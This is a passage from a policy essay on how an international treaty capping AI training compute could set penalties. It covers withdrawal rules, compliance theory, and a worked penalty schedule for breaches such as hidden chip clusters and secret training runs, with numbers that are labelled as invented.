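If a state can escape a penalty by leaving the agreement, the cost of leaving limits how much the penalty can deter it. In the earlier example, a gain of $5 billion and an even chance of proof called for a penalty of $10 billion. If the violator would lose only $6 billion by leaving, it will leave when caught. Its average loss is then $3 billion, so the breach remains profitable. Doubling the penalty would not help, because the violator would still leave. The parties have to raise the cost of leaving above $10 billion, or hold a deposit that the violator forfeits even if it leaves.

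The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, soon after inspectors had demanded access to two suspect sites, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. Finke records that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States still considers North Korea in breach. Refusing to recognise the withdrawal preserved the legal complaint but did not stop the weapons programme.

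States can also leave an agreement without breaching it. The United States lawfully withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences, and has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change. A government that wants to exceed a training cap could give notice, assemble its chips and train openly once the notice period ended. It would owe no penalty, but it would gain less than from a secret run because its rivals could also prepare during the notice period.

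A long notice period therefore helps to deter. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, but Finke recommends four, shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. He worries that a state outside the treaty could suddenly catch up and members would need to respond quickly. Drafters could set the period at four months if the treaty's technical experts confirm such a threat and twelve otherwise.

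They could also stop a party from leaving to avoid an investigation. Finke points to a precedent in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. An AI treaty could similarly delay a withdrawal until inspectors have finished any open case and the party has paid any penalty. A determined government could ignore this rule, but it would leave as an acknowledged violator, and the others would have a firmer legal basis for penalising it.

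A severe penalty can keep states from joining, even if they intend to comply. Suppose the treaty is worth 5 a year to a state that also sees a 2% yearly chance of a wrongful penalty. The state would accept a penalty of at most 250, because above that its expected loss from wrongful penalties would exceed 5 a year. If better evidence halved the chance of a mistake, it would accept up to 500. Careful procedures for the accused can therefore make a larger penalty politically possible.

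### Whether to help violators or punish them

Abram and Antonia Chayes question whether treaties need such penalties at all. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argue that states generally keep their treaty promises, and that most breaches result from ambiguous treaty language, governments' inability to do what they promised, or the time economic changes take, rather than deliberate cheating. Sanctions do nothing about these causes, and states seldom agree to use them. The Chayeses instead recommend clearer rules, open reporting, discussion, and technical or financial help, an approach scholars call the managerial view.

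Governments do not fully control their own officials. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Something similar could happen if a province wanted to protect its leading AI company. A penalty on the national government might make it supervise the province more closely, but the government would also need inspectors who could recognise a forbidden training run.

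Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If the largest training run anyone plans is 10^26 FLOP, every state will obey a cap of 10^27, but that compliance won't show whether penalties matter. A cap of 10^24 would make developers give up runs they want to do. The more they give up, the more they gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty has to be to deter them.

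Both sides have trouble proving their case. States may comply with a treaty because they are cooperative or because it requires little of them, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument is the better guide to a low training cap, because it concerns the temptation to cheat that such a cap creates. The managerial view is a better guide to the paperwork, where governments gain little by breaking the rules. But even there, goodwill is not always enough. The Paris Agreement sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and Finke reports that only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their new emissions targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

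A treaty can combine the two approaches. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia could not meet its deadline under the Montreal Protocol for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other parties arranged money to close its factories and restricted its exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia ended production several years late. For an AI treaty, the right mixture depends on the breach:

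| Breach | Most likely cause | First response | When to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late report** | Poor administration or an unclear rule | A short extension and technical help | If it recurs or the party keeps inspectors out |
| **Small excess at a declared site** | An error in measuring FLOP | Restore an earlier copy of the model and clarify the method | If someone hid the excess |
| **Undeclared chip cluster** | Weak control over companies, or concealment | Inspect and register the chips | If the government knew or blocks access |
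| **Refused inspection** | A deliberate decision | Halt the suspected chips | Immediately, unless access was physically unsafe |
| **Secret run above the cap** | A deliberate decision | Stop the run and secure all copies | Immediately |

The undeclared cluster is the hardest to classify, because a government can pretend to be incompetent. Offering help is a useful test, because a ministry that has lost track of a company's chips has good reason to accept inspectors who will count them, while one that is hiding a training run will try to keep them out. The treaty should therefore limit help to parties that open the site within the time allowed for a challenge inspection, and treat any further delay as obstruction.

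## A worked penalty schedule for an undeclared training run

A government secretly trains a model above the cap, and the other parties have to decide what penalty to impose. Every number in this example is invented.

- The government expects to gain $30 billion (G), and the run does $12 billion of harm to others (H).
- The other parties discover and prove 60% of such runs (p). They stop 30% before the run pays off (q).
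- The violator bears 80% of any penalty (c).
- The most the other parties would impose is $25 billion.

The $25 billion consists of a forfeited deposit of $10 billion, surrendered chips worth $5 billion, and a chip embargo meant to cost $10 billion. The violator can't avoid the first two, but it avoids half the cost of the embargo by smuggling chips. It therefore loses $20 billion, or 80% of the total.

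### Four ways to size the penalty

Before any penalty, the run is worth $21 billion on average, because the government keeps its $30 billion gain 70% of the time. Each dollar of penalty costs the government 48 cents on average (0.6 × 0.8). The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Method | Calculation | Penalty | Average loss to the violator | Average profit left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
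| Retaliation by one complainant that bore a quarter of the harm | 12 × 0.25 | 3 | 1.44 | 19.56 |
| Compensation | 12 | 12 | 5.76 | 15.24 |
| Harm divided by detection | 12 / 0.6 | 20 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Deterrence | (0.7 × 30) / (0.6 × 0.8) | 43.75 | 21 | 0 |

For the same training run, the largest penalty is more than 14 times the smallest. Only the largest removes the profit, and the parties would have to set a slightly higher one for the government to expect a loss.

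Dividing the harm by the detection probability ignores the part of the penalty that the violator evades. Correcting for that gives a penalty of $12 billion / 0.48, or $25 billion, which is also the most the other parties would impose. The government would then pay $12 billion on average, equal to the harm it does, and still expect to make $9 billion. A supporter of efficient breach could accept that result, but parties that want to prevent the run can't.

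### Why $25 billion is not enough

A penalty of $25 billion leaves the government with these results:

- The others stop it in time (30%). The government gains nothing and loses $20 billion.
- They prove it too late (30%). The government gains $30 billion and loses $20 billion, so it is still $10 billion ahead.
- They never prove it (40%). The government keeps $30 billion.

If p and c stay the same, the average loss is fixed at $12 billion, so the average gain has to fall to $12 billion as well, which happens when q reaches 0.6. Since p is also 0.6, the other parties would have to stop every run they detect. The government would then only break even, and four attempts in ten would still succeed.

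Stopping every detected run is plausible at a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a monitored facility from a single point. Outsiders have no such switch for a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other controls do, as dangerous models come to need less computing power, yet the proposals they reviewed concentrate on chips already under control. If the parties can track all new chips, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins, so that initial search deserves a large share of the budget.

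It is more realistic to assume that the parties will always discover some runs too late to stop them. If they stop half of the runs they detect, as in the original example, p has to rise to about 0.86 and q to 0.43 for $25 billion to be enough.

The parties could also agree to impose a larger penalty. At the earlier rate of 40 cents for each dollar the violator loses, raising the penalty from $25 billion to $43.75 billion would raise their own cost from $8 billion to $14 billion. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to the harshest responses, such as military action, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This suggests the limit would rise as governments grew more afraid of AI, but a treaty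 has to work from the day it takes effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes severe economic sanctions as the baseline and finds few concrete proposals for anything likely to work better.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps q at 0.3.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Penalty needed | Favourable value | Penalty needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain (G) | $60 billion | $87.5 billion | $15 billion | $21.9 billion |
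| Detection (p) | 0.3 | $87.5 billion | 1.0 | $26.3 billion |
| Collection (c) | 0.4 | $87.5 billion | 1.0 | $35 billion |

Doubling G has the same effect as halving p or c. But p and c can't exceed 1, so raising only one of them can't bring the penalty within the $25 billion limit. Proving every run would still leave a $1.25 billion shortfall, because most of the proof would come too late. A gain of $17.1 billion or less would bring the penalty within the limit with no other change.

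Of the three, G has the largest effect on the size of the penalty and is the least certain, so it is also the largest source of possible error. The earlier estimates of a commercial lead's value, from $5 billion to $37.5 billion, would require penalties of $7.3 billion to $54.7 billion here, and a military lead could be worth far more.

An inspectorate that can't change G does best to spend its money on stopping runs. At the $25 billion limit, raising q by 0.1 lowers the average profit by $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the same increase in p and $1.5 billion for c.

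Drafters can design the treaty to reduce the gain from a secret run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chips to enforce agreements, assesses an agreement's stability partly by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion and a secret run raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which gives the $30 billion gain. If limits on each side's chips kept that increase to 17 points, the gain would be $17 billion and a penalty of $24.8 billion would be enough.

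The government's gain, G, also depends on how dangerous it thinks the run is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, a treaty would probably need little enforcement. Suppose the government thinks a completed run carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $15 trillion. That expected loss of $15 billion halves its gain, and the penalty needed falls to $21.9 billion. If it puts the chance at one in 10,000, the penalty needed is still $41.6 billion. The paper's argument therefore applies to governments that already take the risk seriously, and a treaty needs penalties to deter the others.

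### A schedule for four breaches

The schedule below keeps the secret run at the $25 billion limit and sets the smaller penalties below it.

| Breach | Aim | Form | Amount | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late report** | Cover the inspectors' costs | Fee | $100,000 a day for up to five days | Second day after the deadline | When a complete report arrives |
| **Refused inspection** | Make delay unprofitable | Daily fine, and a halt to the suspected chips | $600 million a day for two days, then the penalty for a secret run | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | When inspectors get full access; the larger penalty lapses if they find no run |
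| **Undeclared chip cluster** | Deter | Fine and surrender of the hidden chips | $5 billion in all, from (1 − q)G / (pc) with a margin | The day the cluster should have been in the register | The fine stays due; extra inspections end after two clean years |
| **Secret run above the cap** | Deter as far as the limit allows | Forfeited deposit, surrendered chips and a chip embargo | $25 billion | First day of training | The deposit and chips stay forfeit; the embargo ends after 30 months if the violator has given up the model |

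A report that is one day late incurs no fee. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) finds that penalties for minor acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The daily fee for longer delays applies only while inspectors can visit. After the fifth day of fees, the other parties to the agreement treat the missing report as a refused inspection.

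The fine for refusing inspectors is $600 million a day, based on the assumption that each day of delay is worth $400 million to a government hiding a violation. Refusals are always detected, so the fine doesn't need to be raised to make up for any that are missed. The violator bears $480 million of the daily fine, $80 million more than the assumed value of the delay.

For the undeclared cluster, the schedule assumes that having the chips ready for a later run is worth $3 billion. With the same p, q and c, the formula gives a penalty of $4.4 billion, which the schedule rounds up to $5 billion.

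The embargo in the last row is the one sized earlier, at $4 billion a year for 30 months. If the others lifted it sooner, the total would fall below $25 billion. They could threaten to extend it if the violator kept the model, but an extension would exceed what they are willing to impose, and the violator might not believe them.

Until the chip licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose works reliably, the parties would have to cut the power to any suspected chips they can access.

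### Whether each step costs more than the last

The listed penalties rise at every step, from at most $500,000 for a late report to $1.2 billion for two days of refusal, $5 billion for an undeclared cluster and $25 billion for a secret run. But a violator compares the average outcome of each option, which also includes its gains. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Breach | Average gain | Average loss | Result | Result if q is 0.6 |
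|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two days' refusal | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Undeclared cluster | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Secret run | 21 | 12 | +9 | 0 |

The average loss also rises at every step, but the last increase is too small. Going from a hidden cluster to a secret run adds $9.6 billion to the average loss but $18.9 billion to the average gain, so a government prepared to cheat would choose the secret run, the most dangerous breach. The fix is again to raise q, because nobody will impose a higher penalty for the run, and lowering the other penalties would make hiding a cluster profitable.

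Even with q at 0.6, a government that has already hidden a cluster can cut its expected loss from $1.2 billion to zero by using it. It needs a way to declare the cluster that costs no more than using it. An amnesty could provide one during the treaty's first 120 days, the time Scher and colleagues allow for locating and registering clusters. A permanent amnesty would let a government hide its chips and confess only when inspectors came close.

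Refusing inspection needs a separate check, because governments usually refuse in order to hide another breach. A government that is hiding an idle cluster loses $4 billion if it lets inspectors in. If it refuses, it eventually loses $20 billion to protect an asset worth $3 billion, so it should let them in. But a government in the middle of a secret run loses $20 billion if it lets inspectors in and gains nothing. If it refuses and finishes the run, it loses the same $20 billion but gains $30 billion. The schedule ensures that refusing doesn't lead to a lower penalty, but it can't remove the value of finishing the run. Only halting the chips can do that, so the halt has to begin as soon as the government refuses, not two days later.

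Some evidence suggests that grading penalties by severity works. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) compared the sentences of US prison inmates across states over 50 years. Where penalties rose more steeply with the seriousness of the crime, people tended to commit less severe crimes. The study concerns individuals, and differences between states may have other causes.

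*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that the case for steeply graded penalties holds if the same general enforcement effort catches every kind of offence. If the authorities can direct effort at each offence separately, the best penalties are equal, and the authorities can discourage the worst acts by working harder to detect them. Chip records and satellite images help to reveal both hidden clusters and secret runs, so grading makes sense for those two. In principle, the treaty could instead set a $25 billion penalty for every breach and have inspectors look hardest for secret runs, but few governments would join if they could face that penalty for filing a form late.

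Shared fisheries and irrigation systems offer a looser comparison. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. *Taking sanctioning seriously* uses several centuries of records from European common lands and finds that graduated sanctions mattered less than those principles suggest. Commoners who governed themselves used few sanctions, and mainly to protect their most vulnerable resources. This supports keeping the lower half of the schedule light, though villagers who shared a pasture knew far more about each other than rival governments do.

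### Signs that the schedule is failing

A party that files its register late every quarter and pays the maximum fee each time spends $2 million a year to deny inspectors up-to-date information. After the second late register in a year, inspectors should visit, and the party should not be able to pay a fee instead. If most parties are late, the deadline is probably unrealistic and the technical body should extend it.

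*Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* warns that combining graded penalties with increases for repeat offenses can produce inconsistent enforcement. If the maximum fee rose tenfold with each late report, the maximum for the fifth would be $5 billion, the same as the penalty for hiding a cluster. Any increase for repeat offenders should therefore stop well below the penalty for the next more serious breach.

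**Withheld reports.** A government tracking hundreds of thousands of chips will make mistakes. If its registers arrive on time but never contain a correction, it may be hiding those mistakes because it fears the $5 billion penalty for an undeclared cluster. Inspectors can compare the registers with suppliers' records. If those records show 100,000 chips delivered and the register lists 90,000, the government should have a short period to explain the gap without a fine. The treaty also has to protect people who report what their government leaves out. The MIRI draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a breach in itself.

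Governments may have evidence of a breach but not file a complaint because they depend on the violator's trade. If they act on only half of the runs they could prove or stop, p falls to 0.3 and q to 0.15, and the penalty needed rises from $43.75 billion to about $106 billion. Letting the treaty's technical body open a case without a complaint would correct this.

Making a penalty easier to trigger also makes it more likely to fall on an innocent party. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies this trade-off for coalitions that must decide together when to retaliate, using a coalition of four as an example. Suppose each of four governments recognises a real breach 80% of the time, wrongly sees one 10% of the time, and judges independently. If any one of them can trigger the penalty, they punish 99.8% of real breaches but also 34% of innocent parties. If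 three must agree, those figures fall to 82% and 0.4%. One government should therefore be enough to start an inspection, but the $25 billion penalty should need at least three. If only the United States and China decide, an expert panel has to provide the additional judgements.

**Threats to withdraw.** The right response depends on who makes the threat. If a party under investigation threatens to leave, the others should keep its deposit and finish the case. The MIRI draft would also require a departing state to place its large chip clusters under approved control or permanently disable them during its 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues know of no ready precedent for this, and a government determined to leave might refuse. If several parties with clean records threaten to leave, the treaty is probably too burdensome for them. The others could reduce the risk of wrongful penalties or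 allow more exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology, which the draft already permits above the cap.

Inspectors may meet every deadline and still fall behind as the stock of chips grows. If q fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the penalty needed would rise to $53.1 billion without any change in the rules.

In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, deterring a breakout after month 18.9 requires monitoring that costs more than they will pay. If they take two months to respond to a discovery, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and matched safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, delays it to month 25.5. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but they all fall before the MIRI draft's first review conference, at the end of the third year. The technical body should recalculate the schedule at least once a year,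 using practice inspections to measure how quickly it could stop a run.
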